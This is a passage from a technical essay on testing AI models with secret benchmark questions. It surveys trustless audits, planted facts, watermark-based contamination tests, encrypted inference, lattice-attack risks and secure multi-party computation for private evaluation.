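*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what an evaluator wants. In its protocol, ZkAudit, the developer publishes hashes that commit it to its training data and weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then choose any function $F$ of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it calculated $F$ honestly. So an evaluator could ask whether its test questions are in the training data.

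A truthful "no" would show that the developer hadn't trained this model on those questions, but the developer could still have a log of them to use in training the next model. The evaluator would also have to specify $F$, and as Bucknall and colleagues point out, both ZkAudit and the system of South and colleagues assume that the model owner sees the whole audit, so asking "is this question in your data?" would reveal the question again. Sending hashes of the questions would avoid that, but a hash matches only the exact text, so a developer that reworded the questions before training would pass.

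No one can yet run ZkAudit on a frontier model either. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and a small recommender system, with audits costing as little as $108 and $10 respectively. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step, and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest. At the largest model's rate, the same hardware would take about 8,000 years to prove a trillion training tokens, so for now a developer could prove only samples of a large training run.

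### Planting facts

An evaluator who can't prove that the operator kept no queries may still detect the operator using queries that it did keep. For example, the evaluator can plant invented facts in the prompts and later test whether the operator's new models can reproduce them.

Say a prompt mentions in passing that the keeper of a non-existent lighthouse had a pet heron, where the evaluator drew "heron" at random from a list of ten animals. It plants 20 facts like this, each with its own list of ten equally likely answers, and publishes them nowhere. When the operator releases its next model, the evaluator asks the 20 questions and makes the model choose from each list. A model that never saw the prompts has a one-in-ten chance on each, and gets two right on average. The probability of eight or more is

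$$\Pr(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{20} \binom{20}{k} (0.1)^k (0.9)^{20-k} \approx 0.0004$$

This number is trustworthy because the evaluator drew the answer at random. A model may answer "heron" far more often than anything else, but its chance of a match is still one in ten. The evaluator should fix the threshold beforehand and allow for repeated tests, because the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.004 after checking ten models. It should also use different facts for each operator, so that a hit points to the source of the leak.

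Missing a real leak is the bigger worry. If the new model had absorbed 30% of the facts and guessed the rest, it would reach eight correct answers only about 47% of the time. Planting 100 facts would help a lot, since the same model would then get about 37 right, compared with 10 by chance. But a model may not absorb even 30%. Even ten copies of a test set barely moved the scores in Schaeffer and colleagues' contamination experiment, so a fact that appears in a single prompt may leave no usable trace. Repeating the fact across many prompts makes it easier for the model to learn, but also easier for the operator to spot. An operator that extracts only the mathematics problems from its logs will discard the planted facts along with the rest of the text, even if it never notices them.

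### Watermarks and membership tests

The signal is harder to remove if it is in the wording of the questions. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites each question before the benchmark's release, keeping its meaning. At every step, a secret key and the previous two tokens select half of the vocabulary as "green", and the model is biased towards green tokens. In one rewritten physics question, 73% of the tokens were green, compared with about half expected by chance.

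To test a suspect model, the benchmark's owner feeds it the rewritten questions and records its top prediction for the token at each position. A model that has never seen the questions should predict green tokens about half the time. A model trained on them predicts green tokens more often because it has learned some of the bias. A binomial test like the one for planted facts then gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this many green tokens by chance.

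Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, mixing in varying amounts of the watermarked benchmarks. When contamination raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by only 5%, the p-value was already about 0.001. Uncontaminated models had p-values near 0.5. The watermark hardly affected ARC-Easy's usefulness as a benchmark, because the models they tested scored about the same on the rewritten questions and ranked in the same order.

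It is less clear that the method works at lower doses. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that, with a moderate watermark and each test item appearing four times in a corpus of 2 billion tokens, the method missed the contamination but STAMP, the rival method, detected it. STAMP also starts from watermarked rewordings, but it compares the probability the model assigns to the released wording with the probabilities it assigns to versions the owner kept private.

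STAMP is a kind of membership test, a way to look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest such tests look for an unusually low loss. The contamination experiment suggests this could work, since the loss on reference solutions dropped after training on a single copy. But without a private version for comparison, a low loss may just mean that the text is easy to predict. Sander and colleagues cite evidence that membership tests on language models do poorly in realistic conditions, and they criticize many of these tests for lacking a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

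An evaluator can't run the watermark test on a closed model through an API that returns only generated text, because the test needs the model's prediction at every position in the question. Sander and colleagues suggest that the model's owner run the test instead. The evaluator would then again depend on the operator, this time to report its own misconduct, and would have to give it the questions and probably the key. Testing for planted facts requires only the model's ordinary answers, which makes it cruder but more practical.

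All these methods detect training on a log, so an operator can keep a log for years without any of them detecting it. A positive result is strong evidence that the questions reached the training data, but a negative result is possible even if the operator kept every query.

### Sending in an auditor

A human auditor with access to the operator's systems can look for logging directly by reading the gateway's logging settings, following a request through each server that handles it, and checking which employees can open the data stores where copies tend to end up.

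The evaluator could also plant text by sending prompts containing long random strings through its normal account, without telling the operator which prompts they were. A week later, the auditor would search the logs, caches, crash dumps and backups for those strings. A match would be almost conclusive evidence that the operator had kept the prompts, even if it had not yet trained on them. Finding no match would be weaker evidence that the prompts were not kept, because a simple search misses encrypted or compressed copies.

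Finding someone to do this is difficult. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that third-party audits of AI developers are rarely practical, because the auditor needs scarce expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and often no candidate is acceptable to both sides. Their argument is about audits of training, but a search of live storage would be at least as delicate, since it could expose other customers' data. Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each party only what it needs to know. They acknowledge that operators may resist giving up that much control.

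An audit is probably the best available check on a careless operator, because a competent auditor would look in the places where a stray debugging log ends up. It is weaker against a malicious operator, who can leave a machine off the list, since the auditor examines only the machines the operator discloses, and only on the days of the visit. Still, hiding stored queries from an auditor usually takes the cooperation of several employees, any of whom might report it.

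## Running a model on encrypted prompts

An evaluator who cannot find out what an operator stores can try to make the stored data useless to the operator. Homomorphic encryption lets the operator compute on encrypted prompts without decrypting them, so it can log every byte it receives and still be unable to read the prompts.

A test run this way has four steps:

1. The evaluator generates a secret key, which stays on its own computers, and a set of evaluation keys, which it gives to the operator. The evaluation keys help with the calculation but do not let the operator decrypt anything.
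2. The evaluator encrypts a prompt and sends the ciphertext.
3. The operator runs its model on the ciphertext, using its own weights in readable form, and obtains an encrypted response.
4. The evaluator decrypts the response and grades it.

Vitalik Buterin's *Introduction to Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, published on HackerNoon, illustrates the idea with a spam filter. The filter's owner wants to hide its rules, the customer wants to hide their emails, and the encryption lets them do both. The operator of a proprietary model and its evaluator are in the same position.

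Some simpler schemes allow only addition or only multiplication on ciphertexts. A fully homomorphic scheme allows any number of both, which is enough for any calculation. For two bits $x$ and $y$, for example, "and" is $xy$ and "exclusive or" is $x + y - 2xy$.

### A toy example

Most of these schemes rest on learning with errors (LWE), the problem about noisy linear equations that also underlies Poremba's deletion scheme. In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 64, the secret key is $s = 5$, and a message $m$ is a number from 0 to 3. To encrypt $m$, the evaluator picks a random number $a$ and a small error $e$, and computes

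$$b = a s + 16m + e \pmod{64}$$

The ciphertext is the pair $(a, b)$. The factor of 16, called the scale, spaces the messages far enough apart that a small error cannot turn one into another. To decrypt, the evaluator computes $b - as$ modulo 64, rounds to the nearest multiple of 16 and divides by 16.

To encrypt the message 2 with $a = 7$ and $e = 1$, the evaluator computes $b = 35 + 32 + 1 = 68$, which is 4 modulo 64, so the ciphertext is $(7, 4)$. For the message 1, with $a = 11$ and $e = -1$, the ciphertext is $(11, 6)$. The operator, who doesn't know that $s = 5$, adds the two pairs and gets $(18, 10)$ without seeing either message or their sum. The evaluator then computes $10 - 18 \times 5 = -80$, which is 48 modulo 64, and divides by 16 to get 3, the sum of 2 and 1.

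It can also multiply a message by a weight it knows. Multiplying $(11, 6)$ by 3 gives $(33, 18)$, which decrypts to 45, and 45 rounds to 48, which represents 3. A neural network consists largely of sums of inputs multiplied by weights, so these two operations cover much of a model's computation.

Anyone could break the toy scheme by trying all 64 keys. Real schemes replace $a$ and $s$ with long lists of numbers, so each ciphertext gives an attacker one equation in hundreds or thousands of unknowns. Without the errors, an attacker with enough equations could solve them by elimination. But elimination adds and multiplies the equations, which makes the errors grow until they hide the answer.

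### Noise, bootstrapping and packing

The errors grow during legitimate calculations too. In the sum above they happened to cancel, but multiplying by 3 turned an error of −1 into −3. Rounding removes an error of up to 7 in either direction. If the operator multiplies $(11, 6)$ by 9, the result should be 9, which is 1 modulo 4, but the error is now −9, so the evaluator decrypts 0.

Multiplying two ciphertexts is worse because each message multiplies the other's error. The product $(b_1 - a_1 s)(b_2 - a_2 s)$ also contains a term in $s^2$, which the operator must convert back to the usual form with one of the evaluation keys.

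Bootstrapping gets around this limit. The evaluation keys include an encrypted copy of the secret key, which the operator uses to run the decryption procedure on a noisy ciphertext while everything stays encrypted. Decryption removes noise by rounding, so the output is a new ciphertext of the same message, with only the noise that bootstrapping adds. Homeland Security Today's *DARPA Launches DPRIVE* describes the computation this requires as massive.

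Most systems that run language models on encrypted prompts use CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers that treats the noise as rounding error. Each multiplication in CKKS uses up part of the modulus, and bootstrapping restores it. A long calculation between bootstraps therefore needs a very large modulus, which makes every ciphertext bigger and slower to process.

Packing spreads that overhead across many numbers by putting them into one ciphertext. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses ciphertexts with 32,768 slots and a modulus 1,763 bits long. Each ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, so at full size it takes about 29 megabytes. The same 32,768 numbers in ordinary 16-bit form take 64 kilobytes. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 numbers per token, so a 128-token prompt fills 16 ciphertexts,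 or about 460 megabytes at full size.

The operator can add or multiply two ciphertexts in a single operation, but each slot combines only with the same slot in the other ciphertext. To combine the number in slot 1 with the number in slot 2, the operator first has to rotate the ciphertext, which is slow. Much of the research on encrypted language models is therefore about arranging the numbers so that fewer rotations are needed.

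### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes each token's list of numbers through a stack of similar layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). Under encryption, the amount of computation a step needs depends on how easily additions and multiplications can reproduce it.

The matrix products in each layer are manageable because they multiply encrypted inputs by weights that the operator holds in readable form, as in the toy example, which consumes little of the noise budget. Attention, the step in which tokens draw on earlier ones, is harder because it multiplies encrypted numbers by each other. It also compares every token with all the tokens before it, so the amount of computation in this step grows with the square of the prompt's length.

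Softmax converts the attention scores $x_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Homomorphic encryption offers neither exponentials nor division, so the operator has to approximate both. For the exponential, it can use $e^x \approx (1 + x/256)^{256}$, which takes eight squarings in a row. At $x = -1$ this gives 0.3672, while the true value is 0.3679. For division, it can guess a value $y$ for $1/d$ and repeatedly replace $y$ with $y(2 - dy)$. With $d = 3$ and a first guess of 0.3, the next two values are 0.33 and 0.3333. Each extra step in either method multiplies ciphertexts again, which brings the next bootstrap closer.

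Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a layer at a similar size, needs a reciprocal square root, which the operator can approximate in much the same way. The operator also replaces the activation function, a curve applied to each number, with a polynomial that follows the curve over a fixed range. Outside that range, the polynomial's output grows rapidly. The operator can't see the inputs to check whether they are too large, so it has to choose the range in advance. A wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications.

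Choosing the next token also takes a lot of computation. The model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for Llama-3-8B, and an ordinary server picks the highest or samples according to the scores. Finding the highest score under encryption takes 17 rounds of pairwise comparisons, and each comparison needs a polynomial that approximates a sudden jump from 0 to 1.

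### One token at a time

A model produces a response one token at a time, and each token depends on the previous one. An encrypted response of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes through the model in sequence.

An ordinary server caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again for each new token. Cachemir does the same with encrypted keys and values. This saves less work than usual, though, because one token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of a ciphertext, and the operator has to compute on the whole ciphertext anyway.

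The evaluator can spare the operator the hardest step by choosing the tokens itself. The operator sends the encrypted scores to the evaluator, which decrypts them, picks a token and sends it back encrypted. This removes the 17 rounds of comparisons, but the evaluator's computer has to take part in generating every token, and the evaluator receives far more information about the model than an ordinary API customer does.

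Multiple-choice tests avoid most of this. If the response is a single letter, one pass through the model is enough, and the operator only has to return the encrypted scores for A, B, C and D. But few interesting tests of a frontier model still use this format, and a model that reasons before it answers may write thousands of tokens.

### The systems of 2026

Since Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a sceptical assessment in 2025, researchers have run a complete, though small, modern language model on encrypted prompts. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents THEMIS, which runs a 128-token input through all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip. THEMIS was 4.51 times faster than the earlier system THOR, which needed 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. That works out to about 366 seconds, or six minutes, for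 THEMIS.

Without encryption, an H100 takes around 5 milliseconds to read the model's weights (about 16 gigabytes) from memory for one pass, and less than that to do the arithmetic for 128 tokens. If we allow 10 milliseconds for a real server, encryption makes the pass more than 30,000 times slower. That slowdown is hundreds of times worse than the one from FlashProve, Anthropic's zero-knowledge prototype.

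The context is also short. A question of a thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens, twice what THEMIS handled in this test, before the evaluator adds instructions or worked examples. For long inputs, *FESC* (2026) uses encrypted state-space models, which keep a running summary instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. That is a sensible design for a new private service, but it doesn't help an evaluator test the operator's existing model, because replacing the architecture would produce a different model.

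Even when the architecture stays the same, the polynomial approximations make the encrypted model slightly different from the original. THEMIS controls the range of the inputs and sets the error allowed at each step according to its effect on the model's quality. Cachemir tested accuracy on Llama-3-8B, without further training, because it was the most sensitive to approximation of the three models in the study. A small error rarely matters in a one-letter answer, but in a long chain of reasoning one changed token can change everything after it. An evaluator should therefore first run some public questions on both the encrypted and the original model and compare the scores.

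More hardware will help, and dedicated chips might help more. *TurboFHE* (2026) estimates the performance of different ways of splitting an encrypted model across several GPUs and generates the program automatically, but it still describes such inference as needing a lot of computation and memory. DARPA, the American military's research agency, launched its DPRIVE programme in 2020 to develop hardware for homomorphic encryption, but THEMIS, Cachemir and TurboFHE all run on GPUs, which researchers can buy and program today. A chip 1,000 times faster than an H100 at this work would cut the six-minute pass to about 0.4 seconds, still dozens of times slower than an unencrypted one.

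### A thousand questions

THEMIS's speed gives a rough estimate of how long a 1,000-question test of Llama-3-8B would take on one H100. The caching column below assumes the time falls in proportion to the number of ciphertexts, so each new token takes a sixteenth of a full pass, or 23 seconds. This is an idealisation, and both encrypted columns ignore the extra time needed as the text grows beyond 128 tokens.

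| Length of each response | Encrypted, no caching | Encrypted, ideal caching | Ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 4.2 days | 4.2 days | 10 seconds |
| 200 tokens | 2.3 years | 57 days | 33 minutes |
| 10,000 tokens | 116 years | 7.3 years | 28 hours |

The operator can make the waiting time less of an obstacle by giving each question its own chip. With 1,000 chips and ideal caching, the 200-token test would finish in under an hour and a half. At an assumed price of 3 dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about 4,100 dollars, which a serious evaluator could afford.

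Anyone can download Llama-3-8B and test it on their own hardware, where no operator sees the queries. Most models that evaluators can reach only through an API are far larger. If cost rises in proportion to size, the same test on a model with 400 billion parameters would cost about $205,000.

Many large models also save work by routing each token through only a few specialised parts, called experts. Under encryption, the operator can't see which experts each token is routed to. The simplest solution is to run them all and multiply the unwanted results by an encrypted zero, which eliminates the saving.

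These calculations probably understate the difficulty, since someone also has to write and tune an encrypted version of each new model, and an operator has little reason to do that for an outside tester. Encrypted inference is already possible for a short multiple-choice test of a small proprietary model, but it is still impractical for a long reasoning test of a frontier model.

### What the operator still sees, and what it can fake

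Encryption hides the content of the queries, but the operator still sees which account sent them, when they arrived and how many there were. The operator also sees roughly how long each query was, unless the evaluator pads them all to the same length. If the evaluator chooses the output tokens, the number of rounds also reveals the length of the response.

The weights are protected mainly because they stay on the operator's machines, but the results can leak some information about them. In the toy example, the evaluator sent $(11, 6)$ and would get back $(33, 18)$, so it could easily see that the weight was 3. To prevent this, the operator can add a fresh encryption of zero with plenty of extra noise to the ciphertext it returns. This hides how the operator computed the ciphertext without changing the message inside.

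Hiding what the decrypted scores reveal is harder. In Llama-3-8B, the 128,000 scores for the next token are all weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers. An evaluator who collects somewhat more than 4,096 complete lists of scores can use linear algebra to work out that there are 4,096 underlying numbers and learn a good deal about the model's last layer. A test with 1,000 responses of 200 tokens each supplies 200,000 lists. For this reason alone, an operator that keeps its architecture secret might refuse to let evaluators choose the tokens.

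The evaluator can publish accuracy figures but shouldn't release raw scores. CKKS decrypts to a value that still contains the noise, and anyone who has both the ciphertext and that exact value can work out the key. In the toy example, $(7, 4)$ decrypts to 33 before rounding. An operator who learned this would know that $7s = 4 - 33$ modulo 64, and the only solution is $s = 5$.

Encryption does not stop a malicious operator from returning a wrong result. The operator can run a cheaper model on the ciphertexts or alter the output directly. If it adds 16 to the second number of the ciphertext $(7, 4)$, the result, $(7, 20)$, decrypts to 3 instead of 2, with no sign of tampering. In principle the operator could attach a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the right program, but it would have to prove a calculation that is already tens of thousands of times larger than usual.

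Spot checks take less computation, and encryption makes them more effective. The evaluator can mix in public questions that it has already put to the same model through the ordinary API. The operator can't tell these control questions from the secret ones, so it can't behave well on the controls alone. If it cheated on a tenth of all queries, the chance of 50 controls all missing it would be $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. The evaluator would have to allow for small differences caused by the approximations. Matching answers would also show only that the encrypted model is the same as the one behind the API, which could itself be the wrong model.

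### Ciphertexts kept for later

An operator that logs ciphertexts might one day be able to read them. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls this a "harvest-now-decrypt-later" attack, in which someone collects encrypted traffic today and waits for a quantum computer that can break the encryption. Unlike an eavesdropper, the operator doesn't have to intercept the traffic, because it receives every encrypted query along with the evaluation keys. If it recovered one secret key, it could read every query that the evaluator encrypted under that key.

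If someone broke the encryption in 2040, it would do no harm to a mathematics benchmark that its makers replace every year, but questions about weapons stay dangerous for longer. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that officials worry about encrypted data that could still be damaging in ten years.

Cryptographers designed lattice encryption, the family that includes LWE, to withstand quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, that one of its researchers developed with the model Mythos Preview. Signature schemes don't encrypt data, so that attack can't expose a stored prompt. But on 30 November, the company released four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model, and one of them gives a new quantum attack on structured lattices, which efficient homomorphic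 encryption also uses.

In plain LWE, every equation has its own list of random numbers. The structured version instead uses polynomials modulo $x^n + 1$, where $n$ is a power of 2. Multiplying such a polynomial by $x$ shifts each coefficient along by one place, and the last one moves to the start with its sign flipped. A single polynomial therefore stands for $n$ equations, each a shifted copy of the others. This saves a lot of space and time, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

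The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ when the rank, the number of polynomials in each equation, is fixed. This grows faster than any power of $n$ but far more slowly than an exponential. The group is a panel of cryptographers who saw the results two weeks before publication. It found that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for key exchange and signatures. The best older attacks need vastly fewer. The group expects others to improve the attack and still recommends moving to the new standards.

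According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the attack had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

### Does the attack reach encrypted inference?

The reassurances about ML-KEM and ML-DSA don't automatically extend to encrypted inference, because its parameters are very different. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the attack has an advantage only at extremely large degrees $n$, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024. Cachemir uses 65,536, 64 times the largest of these.

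ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping $n$ at 256, while CKKS has a rank of 1 and a very large $n$. The review group points out that the attack's speedup comes from growth in $n$. CKKS also uses the same kind of ring as the two standards. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin counts CKKS among the affected schemes.

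A scheme can be affected by the attack without being broken, and the review group's figures allow a rough check. Suppose the attack takes $n^{c \log_2 n}$ operations for some constant $c$. At $n = 256$ this equals $2^{64c}$, and since the attack actually takes more than $2^{1000}$ operations on the smallest version of ML-KEM, $c$ must be more than about 15. At $n = 65{,}536$ the formula gives $2^{256c}$, which is about $2^{4000}$ with $c$ at that minimum. Cachemir uses parameters chosen for 128-bit security, meaning that the best attacks known at the time take about $2^{128}$ operations. The new attack would beat those only if $c$ were below one half.

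So the published attack very probably doesn't break the parameters that researchers now use for encrypted inference. The estimate is crude, because $c$ depends on the rank and may be much smaller at rank 1. Ryan adds that the modulus and the size of the errors strongly influence whether an attack succeeds, and Cachemir's modulus has 1,763 bits, compared with 12 for ML-KEM. The review group's assessment gives no figure for homomorphic encryption, and the two American standards don't cover homomorphic encryption.

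The longer-term outlook is less reassuring. The review group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Their running time is only slightly better than exponential, but they work on ordinary computers. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein notes on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that Craig Gentry's 2009 homomorphic scheme, with the usual choice of $x^n + 1$, is completely broken by a quantum attack that runs in polynomial time. Gentry's scheme relied on a different problem from today's schemes, so the break doesn't carry over to them, but it does show that a celebrated scheme with this structure can fail.

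An evaluator could fall back on GSW, a homomorphic scheme that relies on plain LWE and that Anthropic's attack doesn't affect. Buterin calls GSW very inefficient, and it would make an already slow method slower. Plain LWE has also been a subject of AI-assisted cryptanalysis. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents a fast quantum algorithm, found by ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, for a closely related problem. The algorithm needs many more clean quantum states than anyone knows how to produce from LWE, so it isn't an attack on LWE.

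Encrypted inference also lacks a safeguard that the review group recommends for other uses, which is to combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. Two computers agreeing on a key can do this easily, but the operator of an encrypted model has to remove any second layer of encryption before it can calculate on the ciphertext, so only one scheme protects the queries in its log. If that scheme weakens, the evaluator can switch to another for its next test but can't re-encrypt the queries the operator has already stored.

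## Splitting the computation between evaluator and operator

Homomorphic encryption leaves all the computing to the operator. With secure multi-party computation (MPC), the evaluator and the operator run the model together, and each holds one random-looking piece of every number in the computation. The prompt is the evaluator's secret, and the weights are the operator's secret. The operator can log every piece it receives, but it can't read the prompt without the evaluator's pieces.

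### Adding and multiplying in pieces

The simplest way to split a number is additive secret sharing. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 64, as in the toy encryption scheme, and the evaluator wants to share the input $x = 7$. It keeps a random number, say 50, and sends the operator 21, because $50 + 21 = 71$, which is 7 modulo 64. The operator learns nothing from the 21, since any value of $x$ could have produced it. The operator shares a weight $w = 5$ in the same way, keeping 30 and sending the evaluator 39.

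Addition requires no communication. The evaluator adds its two shares and gets 25 (89 modulo 64), and the operator adds its own and gets 51. Together these make 76, or 12 modulo 64, which is $7 + 5$.

Multiplication is harder, because the product includes terms that combine one party's share of $x$ with the other's share of $w$. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers and their product, which someone prepares in advance and splits between the parties so that neither knows them. Take the triple 3, 4 and 12. The parties subtract their shares of 3 from their shares of $x$, and their shares of 4 from their shares of $w$, and reveal the two differences, which are 4 and 1. Then

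$$7 \times 5 = (3 + 4)(4 + 1) = 12 + 4 \times 4 + 1 \times 3 + 4 \times 1 = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35$$

The differences are now public, so each party can multiply them by its own shares of the triple. One party also adds the last term, $4 \times 1$. They end up with shares of 35, and neither has seen the other's number or the product.

The differences reveal nothing about the inputs because 3 and 4 were random, but each random number can safely mask only one input. If the parties masked a second input, 9, with the same 3, they would reveal 6, and anyone could see that the second input was 2 more than the first. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) rules out reuse for this reason, so every run of the model uses up fresh material.

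### Why comparisons are expensive

The two parties can compute a whole matrix product in only one exchange, using a triple made of matrices. The non-linear steps, such as softmax and the activation function, are harder. Many of them depend on whether a number is positive, and a party holding the share 50 can't tell, because the answer depends on the other share.

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes two ways to handle this. The older one converts each number into shares of its bits. The parties then work through the bits with their carries, and every "and" of two bits is a small multiplication that requires its own exchange. Comparing two 50-bit numbers takes dozens of these exchanges, and a language model needs millions of comparisons. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) counts about 45 million activation values and 131,072 softmaxes in one 128-token pass through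 Llama2-7B, an older open model from Meta. In the paper's test of CrypTen, a system that converts to bits, running the 110-million-parameter model BERT-base required sending 8.34 GB, about 82% of it for activations, softmax and normalisation.

The newer way is function secret sharing. A dealer prepares two keys that together encode a function, such as "is this number negative?", shifted by a random mask. The parties reveal the masked number, and each evaluates its own key on it. The two results are shares of the answer. Gupta and colleagues built Sigma on this technique and cut the traffic for BERT-base to 0.99 GB, about half of it from the non-linear steps. For Llama2-7B the traffic is 12.07 GB, with about a third from the non-linear steps and most of the rest from matrix products and the rounding that follows them.

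Sigma's saving in traffic requires very large keys. One pass through Llama2-7B uses up 255 GB of them, which took 20 seconds to generate and 217 seconds to send over a fast local network. Sigma's headline time of 23 seconds excludes both steps. Including them brings the pass to about 260 seconds, not much less than the six minutes THEMIS took for a similar model under homomorphic encryption, though on different hardware.

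### Who must not collude

The dealer that makes the triples and keys never sees a prompt and can finish its work before the test begins, but the operator could combine the dealer's records with its own log to read every question. In the example above, an operator that learned the 3 from the dealer could compute the input, $4 + 3 = 7$. So the evaluator has to trust a third organisation, even though Sigma is formally a two-party protocol. The two parties can make the triples and keys themselves, but this requires more cryptography and takes longer.

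Other systems hand the whole computation to outside servers. In FuseFSS, a user splits a prompt into shares for two servers, which must not pool them. PUMA uses three servers. In the usual three-server design, each server holds two of the three shares of every number, so any two servers can reconstruct everything. Outsourcing the computation is convenient for an evaluator, who can send the shares and disconnect. But an operator with a proprietary model would have to split its weights among the same servers, and if they colluded, they could reconstruct the model as well as the test. A court order or a break-in that reached enough of the servers would also expose both.

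The two-party form suits a secret test better because one of the machines belongs to the evaluator, which has no reason to help the operator read the test questions.

Keeping the parties independent also slows the computation. Huang and colleagues point out that non-collusion is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place or under one provider, so they treat long-distance connections as the normal case. Most headline speeds were measured on local networks. Sigma's time for Llama2-7B rose from 23 seconds to 5.7 minutes on a connection with 305 megabits per second of bandwidth and a 60-millisecond delay.

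### Combining MPC with homomorphic encryption

Hybrid protocols use each technique where it is most efficient. *CryptoGen* (2026) uses the typical design for text generation: the operator computes the matrix products on encrypted numbers, and the parties convert the results into shares for the non-linear steps.

In the toy encryption scheme, the evaluator encrypted 1 as $(11, 6)$, and the operator multiplied it by the weight 3 to get $(33, 18)$. To convert this ciphertext into shares, the operator picks a random mask, 2, and subtracts $2 \times 16$ from the second number, which gives $(33, 50)$. The evaluator decrypts this to 1 and the operator keeps the 2, so they hold shares of 3 and can continue with MPC. After the MPC step, the evaluator encrypts its share of the result, the operator adds its own, and the next matrix product begins.

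Each decryption also removes the accumulated noise, so the operator doesn't need bootstrapping. The weights stay on the operator's machines in readable form, and the protocol needs no outside dealer. But the evaluator's computer has to take part in computing every layer of the model.

Hybrids have improved quickly. *EncFormer* (2026) reports 1.3 to 9.8 times lower latency and 1.4 to 30.4 times less MPC traffic than earlier hybrids. It was also 1.9 to 3.5 times faster than homomorphic encryption alone on BERT-base.

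In this design, if a model routes each token to a few experts and the operator computes only those experts, the operator can see which ones were chosen, and this reveals something about the token. In *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the parties select the expert parameters under encryption and then compute only once. With this method, making the model 63 times larger increased the running time by a factor of 15.2.

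### If the operator breaks the protocol

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) audited 62 private transformer inference systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They found that 55 assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol, and only 4 defend against malicious ones.

The assumption saves work because a party can't tell a correct share from a false one. Suppose the parties hold 63 and 36 as their shares of the product 35. If the operator reports 37, the result becomes 36 and the evaluator can't notice. An operator that alters a hidden value and sees how the final result changes may also learn something about that value.

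A common defence is to attach a secret tag to every number. Along with shares of $x$, the parties hold shares of $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is a large random number that neither knows. An operator that adds 1 to $x$ would have to add $\alpha$ to the tag, and it can only guess $\alpha$. The parties check the tags before they reveal the result. With tags, the parties hold a second shared value for each number, and preparing the triples takes more work.

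The overhead of security against malicious parties may be falling. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that Mosformer, their three-party system which has this security, runs about as fast online as leading semi-honest systems on BERT and GPT-2. But those models are small, and the comparison covers only the online phase.

Even a protocol with full malicious security accepts whatever weights the operator enters, including those of a different model. To rule out a swapped model, the operator would still have to prove that it used the weights it had committed to. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for judging before a sale how useful a dataset would be to a secret model, does something close to this. It combines a zero-knowledge proof that the model ran correctly with a maliciously secure step that computes the final score.

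Efficient MPC also requires the operator to disclose the model's architecture, as Rajore and colleagues note. The evaluator's machine performs half of every step, so the evaluator needs to know the number and size of the layers and which functions they use. Developers of frontier models usually keep these details secret, and having to disclose them may deter developers more than the computing time. As with homomorphic encryption, the operator can usually still see the length of each prompt and response.

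### TRUCE

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE for private benchmarking and knew of no earlier work that had tackled contamination this way. Microsoft Research released the software in May 2024. The model's owner and the evaluator both have to agree to a test, and they choose among five settings:

| Setting | Where the model runs | What the parties rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The operator's servers | The operator not to misuse the questions |
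| Open model | The evaluator's machine | The evaluator to run the test correctly |
| Third party | An outside host | The host to protect both the model and the questions |
| Secure enclave | A protected processor | The hardware and its software |
| MPC | One machine for each party | Both parties to follow the protocol |

Rajore and colleagues describe MPC as a way to compute without trusting anyone, but they ran Sigma, which also needs a trusted dealer.

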